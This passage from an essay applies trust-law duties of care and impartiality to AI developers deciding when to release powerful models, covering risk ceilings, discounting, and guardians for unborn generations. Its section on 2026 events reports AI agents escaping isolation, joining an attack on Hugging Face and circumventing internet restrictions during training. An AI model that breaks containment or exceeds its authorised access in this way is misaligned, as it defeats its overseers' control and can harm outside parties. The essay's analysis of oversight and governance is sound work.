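A trustee's duty to verify facts also favours waiting. The board should ask why the experts disagree and whether any of them has a stake in the answer. Adopting the 1% estimate because it permits release would be imprudent even if that estimate later proved right.

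If the tests show that the risk is 1%, expected value would favour release, but a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would forbid it. The ceiling is the better rule for a steward acting for people who never agreed to the risk and cannot opt out of it. The steward can keep testing and improving the model, and release it later when the risk is lower.

### The argument from rivals

A steward deciding whether to release a model should compare release with what would happen if it held back. Putnam took a similar approach when he refused to call manufacturing shares unsafe without considering the alternatives. His opinion gives some support to executives, who may tell the board that waiting is pointless because a competitor will release a similar model anyway. But Putnam gave reasons to doubt the alternatives, such as the poor state of the government's credit at the end of the last war, and a steward likewise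 needs evidence about its rivals.

Even good evidence that a rival will release its model does not by itself justify the steward in releasing one too. Suppose each model carries an independent 5% risk of catastrophe. If only the rival releases its model, the risk is 5%. If both do, it is 9.75%. If the rival is only 60% likely to go ahead, the risk when the steward holds back is 3%. Releasing the steward's model makes the world safer only if it replaces the rival's or makes the rival behave more safely. For example, the steward might win over the rival's customers or fund safety research that the rival then uses.

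A steward's decision can also change what its rivals do. Every developer can make the same argument, and each one that continues gives the others a reason to continue.

People who argue that rivals will take the risk anyway usually profit if the board accepts the argument. The trustee in *Keech v Sandford* was right that the landlord would never have renewed the child's lease, but the court still made him give up the lease he had taken for himself. The case set a rule about loyalty, and a self-interested argument can still be true. But a prudent board would want someone without shares in the company to assess what its rivals are likely to do.

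By September 2026 there was some evidence that the leading American developers might slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and said that leading companies might be close to an agreement, according to Financial Express (2026). The Indian Express (2026) reported that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei's proposal.

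These statements make it harder for any of the four companies to assume that the other three will race ahead. But they are not binding, and four executives cannot speak for developers in China or other American companies. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The White House accord later that month covers controls and auditing, not the speed of development.

A developer that sincerely fears its rivals could promise to pause if they do, and let outsiders check that it keeps the promise. Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. If other companies followed, a board could decide whether to pause based on reports about its rivals instead of its executives' guesses.

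### The events of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI was supposed to have isolated the agents. It did not know about the attack at the time, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public until its AI models are safe* (Raj, 2026).

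A court would judge OpenAI's care by its precautions, not by the damage alone. It would ask how OpenAI had isolated the agents, who had tried to break that isolation before the test, and who was monitoring the test with the power to stop it. Trustees who delegate work must set limits on it and check it periodically. Software is not an agent in the legal sense, but a court could reasonably expect at least as much supervision of it.

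The court would also ask what the directors knew. OpenAI has a safety committee, so it is better placed than Blue Bell was. But after *Marchand*, the committee would be a weak defence if nobody reported to it on how well the company could contain its agents.

OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, for models it was preparing to deploy. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. According to the Associated Press, it said it would resume training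 only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Courts do not judge by hindsight, so the September incident does not prove that restarting in August was imprudent. But the directors had a striking warning in July, so a court would want to see what they told engineers to fix, who tested the repairs, and which test results would have kept the training stopped. "Confident" is too vague unless the board has written down what would make it confident.

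At the end of September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. This looks like the most prudent of OpenAI's decisions, because the company acted on a known defect and can still release the model later. A court would ask whether OpenAI had set its pass mark before it saw the results. It would also ask how staff were still using the model, because the July and September incidents happened during testing and training, and keeping a model from the public does not prevent such accidents.

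Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company removed that unconditional promise from its safety policy in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Changing a rigid rule can be prudent, because a pause that merely let a more careless company take the lead could increase the danger. But a court would want to see Anthropic's evidence that its competitors would have continued, and its reasons for thinking its own models would make the result safer. It would also ask who decided how large a lead was "significant", and whether anyone without a financial stake had reviewed the change. The company's trustees were the obvious people to review it, because they hold no shares.

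In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By then, its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. These later pauses show that Anthropic was still willing to stop some work without the old promise, but not that it would stop developing a model while a competitor was close behind, which was the case the February change concerned.

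Altman came closest to setting a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. In September, after warnings from Anthropic researchers, he told *Fortune* that a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade was "unacceptable". The Indian Express reported that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. It said he also rejected risks of 8% and 6%, but he did not say whether 1% would be acceptable.

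He also said, Raj reported, that OpenAI would not go public until it could make "confident safety claims", because a listing now might push it to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. That is a sensible precaution, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the same time from private investors, who also have expectations.

A court would hold Altman to the expertise he claims, and ask what OpenAI's estimate of the risk was and how the company reached it. If nobody at OpenAI can estimate the risk, a percentage limit on it cannot stop a release. The board would have to decide in advance which test results, such as an agent escaping from isolation, count as exceeding the limit.

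## Impartiality between people alive now and future generations

A board that delays a model to make it safer makes people alive now wait for its benefits, and many of the people it protects have not been born. The sister in the family trust faces a similar conflict between the widow's income and the children's capital. Trust law has handled that conflict for more than two centuries, but what was at stake was always money, which someone could repay.

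### Income and capital

The English estate in *Howe v Earl of Dartmouth* (1802) included annuities that would pay for some years and then stop. Like the shares that Putnam ruled out in the Harvard College case, they would leave nothing for later beneficiaries. According to *Leaseholds and the Rule in Howe v. The Earl of Dartmouth*, the resulting rule is that trustees must sell wasting or hazardous assets and buy authorised investments, and until they do, they may pay the income beneficiary only what the new investments would have earned. England dropped the rule for new trusts in 2013 because trustees now usually balance a portfolio as a whole.

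The England and Wales Court of Appeal's decision in *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992) shows that the later standard is looser. William Nestle died in 1922, leaving a fund of about £50,000 with a bank as trustee. His widow received an annuity, his two sons then received the income, and his granddaughter Georgina received the capital, £269,203, in 1986. Prices had risen twentyfold, so the fund would have needed to reach £1 million to keep its value. For decades the bank had misunderstood its power to buy shares and never asked a lawyer about it. It had also bought government bonds that paid the sons, who lived abroad, an income free of British tax.

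Georgina Nestle lost because she could not prove that a breach of trust had cost her money. The trial judge preferred to say that a trustee must act "fairly", rather than use the old image of holding the scales equally. On appeal, Lord Justice Staughton added that a trustee who had checked the facts could favour income if the income beneficiary was living in poverty and the other beneficiary was already wealthy. A Canadian article, *Policing Investment Decisions of Trustees*, says it is hard to give the duty "a practical bite" when either side complains about investments.

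In the United States, when a trust pays income to some beneficiaries, section 79 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts requires that income to be reasonably appropriate to the trust's purposes and to present and future interests. Under a "power to adjust", trustees in most states can also move money between income and capital. Suppose the sister in the family trust buys the shares that pay 1% and grow by 6% a year. In the first year she can move $30,000 of the growth to the widow, who receives $40,000 in total. The capital still grows by 3%, which matches inflation, so neither the widow's income nor the children's inheritance loses value.

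### Where the comparison with AI fails

People alive now are like the widow, because early release would bring them new medicines and cheaper services sooner. The capital corresponds to humanity's survival and its control over AI, since without them, later generations would get nothing. *Howe* suggests that a steward should not benefit the living in ways that could destroy the inheritance, and section 79 suggests that the steward cannot make them wait indefinitely either. A steward could make something like an adjustment by releasing a model that only designs drugs and holding back a more general one until it is safer.

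But money cannot make up for the worst losses. If Georgina Nestle had won, the bank could have paid her. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Money also cannot fully compensate the living for a delay. A government could borrow to improve health care while people wait, leaving later taxpayers to repay the debt, but that would not save a patient whose disease has no treatment yet.

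The people who receive the capital of a family trust will also usually exist whatever the trustee does. Georgina Nestle was born twenty years after the trust began, but her birth did not depend on whether the bank bought bonds or shares. A decision about AI, however, could determine whether later generations exist and who is in them.

### The planetary trust

In *The Planetary Trust* (1984), the international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss applied trust law to the environment. She treated each generation as both a beneficiary and a trustee for later generations, so it may use the planet but must pass it on in no worse condition than it received it.

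- **Conservation of options:** Each generation should leave enough natural and cultural diversity for later ones to solve their own problems and live by their own values. A government that used AI to make its rule permanent would violate this even if everyone lived comfortably.
- **Conservation of quality:** A generation may use things up if it leaves something as good in their place. It could spend scarce metals on computer chips, for instance, if the research they made possible produced good substitutes.
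- **Conservation of access:** People alive now should have fair access to what earlier generations left, and should preserve that access for later ones. A steward could not lock away a safe medical model for the sake of posterity.

Her later article *Marshalling the Planetary Trust* (2024) extends the duty to business, which it says must consider the future in its decisions.

These principles would forbid a steward from gambling with the future for a small convenience. They do not specify how much risk of leaving the planet worse off is acceptable, and every choice about advanced AI carries some of that risk.

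### A two-year delay

Suppose a steward could release a powerful model today with a 5% risk of permanently losing all the later benefits of AI, or release it after two more years of safety work with a 2% risk. Waiting gives up two years of AI's benefits but reduces the risk of the permanent loss by 3 percentage points. Waiting is therefore right if that loss would be greater than about 67 years of benefits (2 ÷ 0.03).

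The answer depends on how much of the future the steward counts. If the benefits last for ever and the steward discounts them at a yearly rate *r*, their total value is 1/*r* times one year's benefit. The choice changes at a rate of 1.5%, because 1/0.015 is about 67.

| Benefits counted | Size of the loss | Gain from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years, for people alive now | 40 units | 1.2 units | Release |
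| 1,000 years | 1,000 units | 30 units | Wait |
| For ever, discounted at 3% | 33 units | 1 unit | Release |
| For ever, discounted at 1% | 100 units | 3 units | Wait |

The calculation leaves out the value of people's ordinary lives. If the permanent loss is extinction, people alive now would lose those lives as well as the benefits of AI. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and a year of ordinary life is worth as much to them as a year of AI's benefits. Their loss is then 80 units, the gain from waiting is 2.4 units, and waiting is better even without counting future generations.

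Some people whom AI might have saved will also die during the delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 124 million in two years. Cutting the risk of extinction by 3 percentage points would prevent 240 million deaths on average among eight billion people. So waiting would save more of the people alive now, even if AI could have prevented every death during the delay.

The fall from 5% to 2% is the least certain number. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of slowing AI development, points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. If two years reduced the risk only to 4%, the loss would have to be more than 200 units to justify waiting. In Gan's main scenario, a developer first devotes all its computing power to safety, then resumes development with extra safety research. This cuts the risk of catastrophe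 from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. But the scenario's numbers come from one research group's judgements.

### Discounting later people

A steward who discounts at 1.5% a year gives one unit today the same weight as about 1,700 units in 500 years. Whether this is impartial depends on the reason for discounting.

Trustees discount future money because they can invest the money they have now, so a promise of $100 in ten years is worth less than $100 today, whoever receives it. But a trustee may not treat later beneficiaries' interests as less important merely because their turn comes later. Likewise, an impartial steward has no reason to give a person's suffering less weight because she will be born in 2300. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called that kind of discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928.

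Economists also discount because later generations will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. That is a good reason to spend less now on making them slightly richer, but a poor reason to accept a risk that they will have nothing.

A better reason is that humanity might die out from some other cause before the later benefits arrive. If other dangers had a 2% chance of ending humanity each year, the expected loss in the example would be only about 50 units, and the steward should release the model. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes the related claim in its subtitle that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it. But with a 2% yearly risk, humanity would have only about a 13% chance of surviving a century, so few people would accept a rate that high for this reason alone.

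### People who cannot wait

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live about 1,400 years on average. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, that threshold would be 33%.

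A steward can usually delay release temporarily instead of forever. In the basic version of Bostrom's model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the starting risk is 5%, the best delay is at most about eight months at every listed rate of safety progress. By his method, releasing the AI in the two-year example now would give people an average of 1,330 more years of life, and waiting would give them about 1,307.

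This result depends on an unrealistic death rate. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die every year until superintelligence arrives, in order to produce an average of 40 remaining years. That would be 200 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million, or 0.8% of the population. Most people alive now will die decades from now, so a short delay harms them much less than his model implies. With the actual death rate, waiting two years would give people about 1,353 years of life on average. So even on Bostrom's other assumptions, the average person should prefer to wait.

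Some people should not accept the delay. An 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying each year has a 19% chance of dying during the delay, which lowers her risk from AI by only 3 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old gives up very little. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. An impartial steward must at least consider their interests, though whether it may give them extra weight is a separate question. It should also check the facts, as Staughton required of a trustee who favours a needy beneficiary. New treatments usually need years of clinical trials, so a patient with two years to live might not benefit from a model released today.

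In Bostrom's model, unlike in the two-year example, discounting can favour a longer delay. If the starting risk is 50% and safety work reduces it by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. This is because the main reward for launching is centuries of extra life, most of it far in the future, whereas a failed launch kills people soon. But if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because people would want the improvement sooner.

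In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he leaves future generations for later work. He tentatively favours moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers could learn most by studying the actual system. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. Häggström is 58 and worries that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65. A critic commenting on the forum LessWrong expects people to quote the paper's surgery metaphor in support of acceleration, despite Bostrom's disclaimer.

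### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk society should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, using advanced AI for a year raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Under these assumptions, society should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the expected loss from the 1% risk equals the gain from 10% growth. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption (roughly $250,000 versus $40,000).

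The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. How long society should use AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma).

| Value of γ | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (loses value slowly) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
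| 3 (loses value quickly) | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop at once in all three cases. The decision can therefore depend on a difference of one percentage point, and nobody can yet estimate the risk that reliably. Jones says he made up both figures for illustration, so the table does not show how much risk is acceptable. He also finds that much larger risks can be acceptable if AI extends people's lives, because extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

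Population size and the discount rate both cancel out of Jones's simplest model, so someone who cares a lot about future generations would choose the same stopping point as someone who cares little about them. They cancel because stopping AI in the model gives up the extra growth forever, so the losses and gains both last indefinitely. In the two-year example, the drawback of waiting is temporary but the possible loss is permanent, so the discount rate determines the answer. Future generations are therefore a stronger reason to delay AI than to abandon it.

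Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of pausing. In results from corrected code published in August 2025, a pause was sometimes best. Society could also spend more on safety without pausing. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Jones later estimated that it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI.

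### Longtermism

Longtermists hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued that effects on the far future matter most in many of today's most important decisions. They reasoned that people matter equally whenever they live, and that vastly more people could live in the future than are alive now. If humanity could enjoy the benefits of AI for a million years, a two-year delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk of losing them by only two in a million.

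Longtermists would not delay advanced AI forever, because humanity faces other dangers in the meantime. Suppose safe AI would end the risk of extinction from nuclear war and engineered diseases. A two-year delay that cuts the extinction risk from AI by 3 percentage points would then make extinction less likely only if those other dangers add less than about 1.5 percentage points of risk a year. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity.

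The argument also depends on how dangerous AI is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists consider AI the leading existential risk of this century. If their reasons are weak, spending on present problems such as poverty and global health becomes relatively more attractive.

Longtermists are right that an impartial steward cannot ignore people just because they are not yet born. But trust law does not simply add up everyone's interests and favor the larger group. Even if the man who set up the family trust had two hundred grandchildren waiting for the capital, his sister, as trustee, would still owe his widow an income. By analogy, a steward could delay a dangerous model for the sake of later generations, but it would still owe the living whatever benefits it could safely provide.

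### The non-identity problem

It is harder to explain what a steward owes a particular future person. The philosopher Derek Parfit described this difficulty, known as the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A child conceived a month later would be a different child. Any decision that changes people's jobs, homes and relationships also changes when they have children and with whom, so after a few generations the population is made up of entirely different people.

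Suppose a steward releases a model too early, and a government uses it to build a surveillance state that lasts for centuries. A woman born there in 2200 has little freedom, but her life is still worth living. If the steward had waited, she would never have been born, so she cannot say that the early release made her worse off. She would have the same problem as Georgina Nestle, who lost her case because she could not prove that she would otherwise have had more money.

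A duty to a purpose largely avoids this problem, because a steward can fail to achieve a purpose without making any particular person worse off. The court that stopped the Manhattan hospital from closing did not need to identify a future patient who would suffer. If the purpose is for AI to benefit humanity, a steward that caused a lasting tyranny would have failed, regardless of who was born under it. Brown Weiss's test similarly compares the condition of the planet from one generation to the next. The legal scholar Jeffrey Gaba takes a different approach, asking what virtue requires of people alive now.

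A steward needs to know what its purpose means for people who do not yet exist. The strict reading of OpenAI's "benefits all of humanity" compares each person's life with the life they would have had without AGI. This works for someone alive today but makes no sense for someone who would not exist without AGI. For later generations, the purpose therefore needs a standard based on the conditions they inherit, such as whether they are free and can still change course.

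The purpose also has to make clear whether the survival of humanity matters in itself. If a steward had to consider only people who will exist whatever it does, extinction would count as a harm only to those who died in it. Anthropic's certificate refers to the "long-term benefit of humanity", which gives its directors and trustees a textual reason to count the loss of later generations too. OpenAI's wording can include later generations but does not mention the long term.

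## How the unborn can be represented

Georgina Nestle could sue as an adult over decisions the bank had made before she was born. A lawsuit by someone born after an AI disaster would come too late, so somebody else has to represent later generations before the steward acts. Trust law provides several ways to do this, because families often leave money to grandchildren who have not been born yet.

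### Who can speak for an unborn beneficiary

Suppose the man in the family trust had left the capital to his future grandchildren, and his sister now wants to buy the trust's house. The widow can consent for herself, but someone else has to decide on the grandchildren's behalf.

| | Who speaks | Who chooses the speaker | What the speaker can stop | If the speaker errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian ad litem, or another court-appointed representative | Usually a lawyer with no stake | A judge | Can refuse consent and oppose the sale, but the judge decides | The result normally binds the grandchildren |
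| Virtual representation | A living person with the same interest | Nobody, because the statute applies by itself | Can refuse consent or sue | The result binds the grandchildren unless the speaker had a conflict |
| Variation of Trusts Act 1958 (England) | The judge | The state | Any change to the trust that would not benefit them | An appeal court can reverse the order, but otherwise it binds them |
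| Attorney general (charitable trusts only) | The state's law officer | Voters, in most states | Can sue, and can oppose deals that need a court's approval | Voters can elect someone else |

A guardian ad litem speaks for someone in a particular lawsuit. Section 305 of the Uniform Trust Code also lets a judge appoint a representative who can act outside court. The Maine Legislature's version, *Appointment of representative*, allows this if nobody represents the unborn or if their existing representation might be inadequate. Kansas also lets the trustee hire the representative, according to the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Appointment of representative*. An AI steward should not have that option, because it could hire someone likely to agree with it. The standard of conduct for representatives can also be low. Colorado requires good faith, which a text from the Colorado Bar Association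 defines as "honesty in fact", so a representative who honestly misread a safety report would probably meet the standard.

In *Chapman v Chapman* (1954), the House of Lords held that English courts had no general power to agree to changes to a trust for people who could not consent. Parliament responded by giving courts that power in the *Variation of Trusts Act 1958* (XXIV Old Buildings, 2017). Under the Act, a court may approve a change on behalf of "any person unborn" only if it would benefit that person.

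Judges apply this test with some flexibility. In Law Journals' *Swan & ors v Gibbs & ors* (2020), the court considered a plan's changes "together and in the round" and approved it, although it would remove a possible right to capital from any further child that a man named James had before his eldest turned 25. That is reasonable for one child who may never be born, but later generations are different because they will almost certainly exist unless the disaster happens.

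None of these devices fits an AI steward exactly. The first three protect only beneficiaries, so they don't cover humanity, which is not legally a beneficiary. The attorney general can defend later generations only through a charity's purpose, and Anthropic's Trust is not a charity. A new statute or the steward's own terms would therefore have to provide a guardian for future people. In a Delaware purpose trust, the enforcer could be that guardian.

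### Why people alive today have a conflict

Virtual representation would be the easiest solution, since billions of living people could speak for the unborn. But section 304 of the Code, which Maine enacted as *Representation by person having substantially identical interest*, allows it only if the representative has a substantially identical interest in "the particular question or dispute" and no conflict of interest with the person represented.

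A living grandchild could speak for future siblings in objecting to a cheap sale of the house, because any loss to the trust would come partly from her own share. She could not speak for them on whether to divide the capital now, since each new sibling would reduce her share. The Illinois General Assembly's *Representation by person having substantially identical interest* is slightly more relaxed, requiring only a "substantially similar" interest and ruling out only "material" conflicts.

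Someone alive today could represent later generations on whether a steward's directors had overpaid a company they owned, but she would fail the test on the timing of a release. Suppose six more months of testing would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.6%. By the method used for the two-year delay, the testing gives up half a year of AI's benefits and is worthwhile only if more than 125 years are at stake (0.5 ÷ 0.004). A 20-year-old with 60 years to live has 120 at stake, counting both ordinary life and AI's benefits, so even she should narrowly prefer immediate release. An older or sicker person would have a stronger reason to prefer it. Later generations together have far more than 125 years at stake, so they should prefer the testing.

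Safety spending creates a similar conflict, because today's customers pay for it through higher prices while much of the protection goes to people born later. Parents can't easily solve this by representing their unborn children, because the Code lets them do so only if they have no conflict of interest, and a mother whose living daughter needs a new drug clearly has one.

A court-appointed guardian could bring back the same conflict. The Colorado Bar Association's *Part 3 Representation* notes that a representative may consider general benefits to living members of the represented person's family. This makes sense in a family trust, since a baby benefits if its parents avoid a bitter lawsuit. But a guardian for all future people could use the same rule to justify an early release that mainly helped the living, so the order appointing her should exclude that rule.

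### Children who sued for later generations

In 1990 a group of Filipino children, acting through their parents, asked a court to cancel every timber licence in the country. They sued for themselves and for future generations, according to *Oposa vs Factoran* (2024), a digest of the case. The trial judge dismissed the claim, but the Supreme Court revived it in 1993. In a passage reproduced in HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Minors Oposa v. Secretary of the Department of Environment and Natural Resources* (1993), the court reasoned that every generation has a responsibility to the next, and that the children were also carrying out that responsibility when they asserted their own right to a sound environment.

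The ruling allowed the claim to proceed but did not itself cancel any licences. Because the children had rights of their own, the court did not have to decide whether the unborn could sue without them.

*The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* (Krajnyák, 2023) lists the case beside later climate lawsuits, which have had mixed results. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ordered parliament to plan emissions cuts beyond 2030, but it based the order on the future freedom of people who were already alive. In 2022 an Australian appeal court rejected a claim by children. Living children can represent later generations fairly well on forests and climate, where early protection helps both. They represent them less well on AI, because a child with a serious illness might gain from its early release.

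### Public offices for future people

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner for about ten years. The commissioner advises public bodies and can review whether they take enough account of the long term. A body under review must supply evidence and respond to the recommendations, but it does not have to follow them. Commissioners had used this power of review only twice by March 2026, according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Derek Walker, the current commissioner, told the committee it was "not a strong power" but was the strongest he had.

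His predecessor, Sophie Howe, said that threatening a review had sometimes been enough to get action. In 2019 the Welsh Government cancelled a £1.4 billion motorway she had opposed, though the first minister gave cost as one of his reasons. But the government refused when Walker asked it to reserve a growing share of its budget for preventing problems such as ill health.

Money also limits the commissioner's work. The office has 23 staff, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Biodiversity and resilience of ecosystems report* (2025). Ministers set its funding, and a change in accounting rules stops it from saving up for expensive reviews. The committee recommended that the parliament appoint and fund the commissioner instead, and that the next government consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges. Jane Hutt, then the responsible minister, had told the committee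 that she saw no need for stronger enforcement.

After the election in May 2026, these decisions passed to a new government and parliament. Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, includes AI among his areas of focus in his plan for the coming years, *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026). But the Act covers public bodies such as councils and health boards, so he could not review a private AI developer.

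Hungary's parliament elected its first ombudsman for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. He led an independent office until 2012, when a reorganisation turned the post into a deputy position under the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. Fülöp resigned that year, according to the Commissioner's office in *The Role of the Ombudsman*. Converge, a European research project, reported that the reorganisation left the deputy with four staff.

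The ombudsman's reports are not binding, and only the Commissioner can take the ombudsman's cases to the Constitutional Court. But some of those cases have succeeded. In 2015 the court struck down clauses that would have let other state bodies take over nature reserves from the national parks, and it cited the ombudsman's opinion. In 2020 it found parts of a forestry law unconstitutional after the ombudsman asked the Commissioner to challenge them. Debisso and Szabó (2021), in *An Institution for a Sustainable Future*, describe both cases and think the merged office works well. Szabó is a former ombudsman, so their praise warrants some caution.

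The court could act because Hungary's constitution requires the state and everyone else to preserve natural resources for future generations. In a later climate case, the Constitutional Court considered the same clause and called on parliament to legislate by 30 June 2026. Wales has no comparable constitutional duty for its commissioner to enforce.

Israel gave its commissioner for future generations more power, including the ability to delay legislation. Two academics told the Welsh committee that this led to the post's abolition after a single term. The same could happen to a guardian who can delay an AI release, especially if the people she delays control her budget.

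### A guardian at the hearing

Suppose a steward's terms require a court's approval before it releases its most powerful models. The steward applies to release one in thirty days and estimates the risk of extinction at 1%. The judge appoints a guardian for people not yet born and a separate lawyer for patients the model might soon help.

The guardian first needs to know how the steward arrived at 1%, so she needs to see all the test results, including the failures, along with incident reports, staff objections and the evidence about what rivals will do. Her experts should also be able to run their own tests on the model, because a summary could leave out the same things the steward's engineers missed. Some of this information would be dangerous to publish, so the court would have to restrict who sees it.

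Her team would need people who can test AI models, specialists in computer security and biology, someone experienced in estimating rare risks, and a trust lawyer. Fifteen people at $600,000 a year each would cost $4.5 million for six months. Computing and outside laboratories would add $15 million, for a total of about $20 million, or 0.2% of the $10 billion that an early release earned in the earlier example. The steward should pay this into a court account before the hearing, with no refund if the guardian objects. An office the size of the Welsh commissioner's could probably handle one such case, but five developers each releasing two models a year would produce ten cases a year.

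Most people with the right skills have worked for AI companies. Excluding all of them would leave the guardian with too few experts, but she can require them to sell their AI shares and disclose their former employers. She should not be able to take a job with the steward for some years after she leaves the role.

The guardian's objection should automatically stop the release for, say, sixty days, after which only the judge could extend the delay. If she could only comment, the steward might release the model before she had finished reading the evidence. A permanent veto would give her too much power, because one unelected person could then deny a treatment to everyone alive.

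Suppose her experts find that the steward never tested how large groups of the model's agents behave together. They estimate that six more months of work would reduce the risk to 0.6%. Under a test like the English one, the judge would ask whether immediate release benefits the unborn, and on these figures it does not. But the steward also has duties to the living, so the judge must still decide how heavily to weigh the interests of the unborn against theirs. The judge might allow hospitals to use a restricted version while testing continues.

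The guardian may wrongly agree to a release or wrongly object to one. If she agrees because of misleading evidence, the court's order should not stay in force once better evidence appears. She should therefore remain in post after the release and keep receiving incident reports. If she objects without good reason, patients suffer, so she should give written reasons that the judge can review. Making her personally liable for honest mistakes would probably lead her to object to everything, but she should be liable if she hides a conflict of interest.

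### Knowing what future people will want

A guardian of the unborn cannot ask them for instructions, and she may misjudge what they will want. Someone planning in 1900 for the people of 2026 might have saved coal and stables for them. People in 2200 may care less about privacy than we do, or prefer the company of machines, so a guardian who claims to speak for them may just be defending her own tastes.

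English judges faced a version of this problem in *Re Weston's Settlements* (1969), when the Court of Appeal refused to approve moving two family trusts to Jersey, although the move would have saved a lot of tax. Lord Denning thought the children would be better off growing up in England. He was right that benefit means more than money, but his low opinion of life in Jersey may have reflected his own taste.

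A guardian can do most of her work without guessing at future people's tastes. Almost anything they might want to do requires them to be alive, reasonably healthy and able to choose. Brown Weiss's principle of conservation of options rests on a similar idea. A guardian can therefore oppose an AI release that risks extinction, an engineered plague or a permanent dictatorship without knowing what people will enjoy in 2200.

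This approach also accounts for the possibility that AI could shape what people want, which a forecast of preferences would miss. Children who grow up under constant surveillance might say they are content with it, but a guardian can still object in advance that they will have no way to end it if they change their minds.

But survival, health and open choices can conflict. A worldwide monitoring system might cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5% but be impossible for any later government to dismantle. The guardian could ask for a system that expires after ten years unless governments renew it. If only a permanent system would work, she has to decide how much freedom to give up for a half-point cut in extinction risk, and people born later might reasonably disagree with her decision.

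The interests of future people can also conflict. Someone born in 2030 might need a medicine that an early release would provide, whereas someone born in 2300 mainly needs the technology to arrive safely. A single guardian for both would have the kind of conflict that disqualifies a virtual representative, so the court might have to appoint one guardian for people born in the next few decades and another for those born later.

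## Whether an impartial steward may favour the worst-off

People alive at the same time also compete for a steward's help. A developer with limited computing power could give some of it to schools in Malawi or sell it to banks in London, and a duty of impartiality would require it to consider both. Trust law would usually let it prefer the schools because their pupils are poorer. Whether it should prefer them, and how strongly, depends on what impartiality means morally.

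### What trust law allows

The *Impartiality* section of the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes (2019) adds to the Uniform Trust Code's wording by stating explicitly that a trustee need not treat beneficiaries equally. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Impartiality*, a trustee must also consider any sign that the settlor meant to favour someone.

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Edge & Ors v Pension Ombudsman & Anor* (1999) gave English trustees even more freedom. In 1993 the trustees of a pension fund for the staff of industrial training boards learned that the fund had a surplus of £29.9 million and would lose part of its tax exemption unless they reduced the surplus. They spent £6.6 million on better pensions for members who would still be working on 1 April 1994, and cut contributions by £2.9 million for employees and £10.9 million for employers. Existing pensioners received only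 their usual cost-of-living increases. Eric Nicholson, who had worked for more than 25 years and was about to lose his job three months before the cut-off date, complained to the Pensions Ombudsman. The ombudsman found that the trustees had breached their duty of impartiality.

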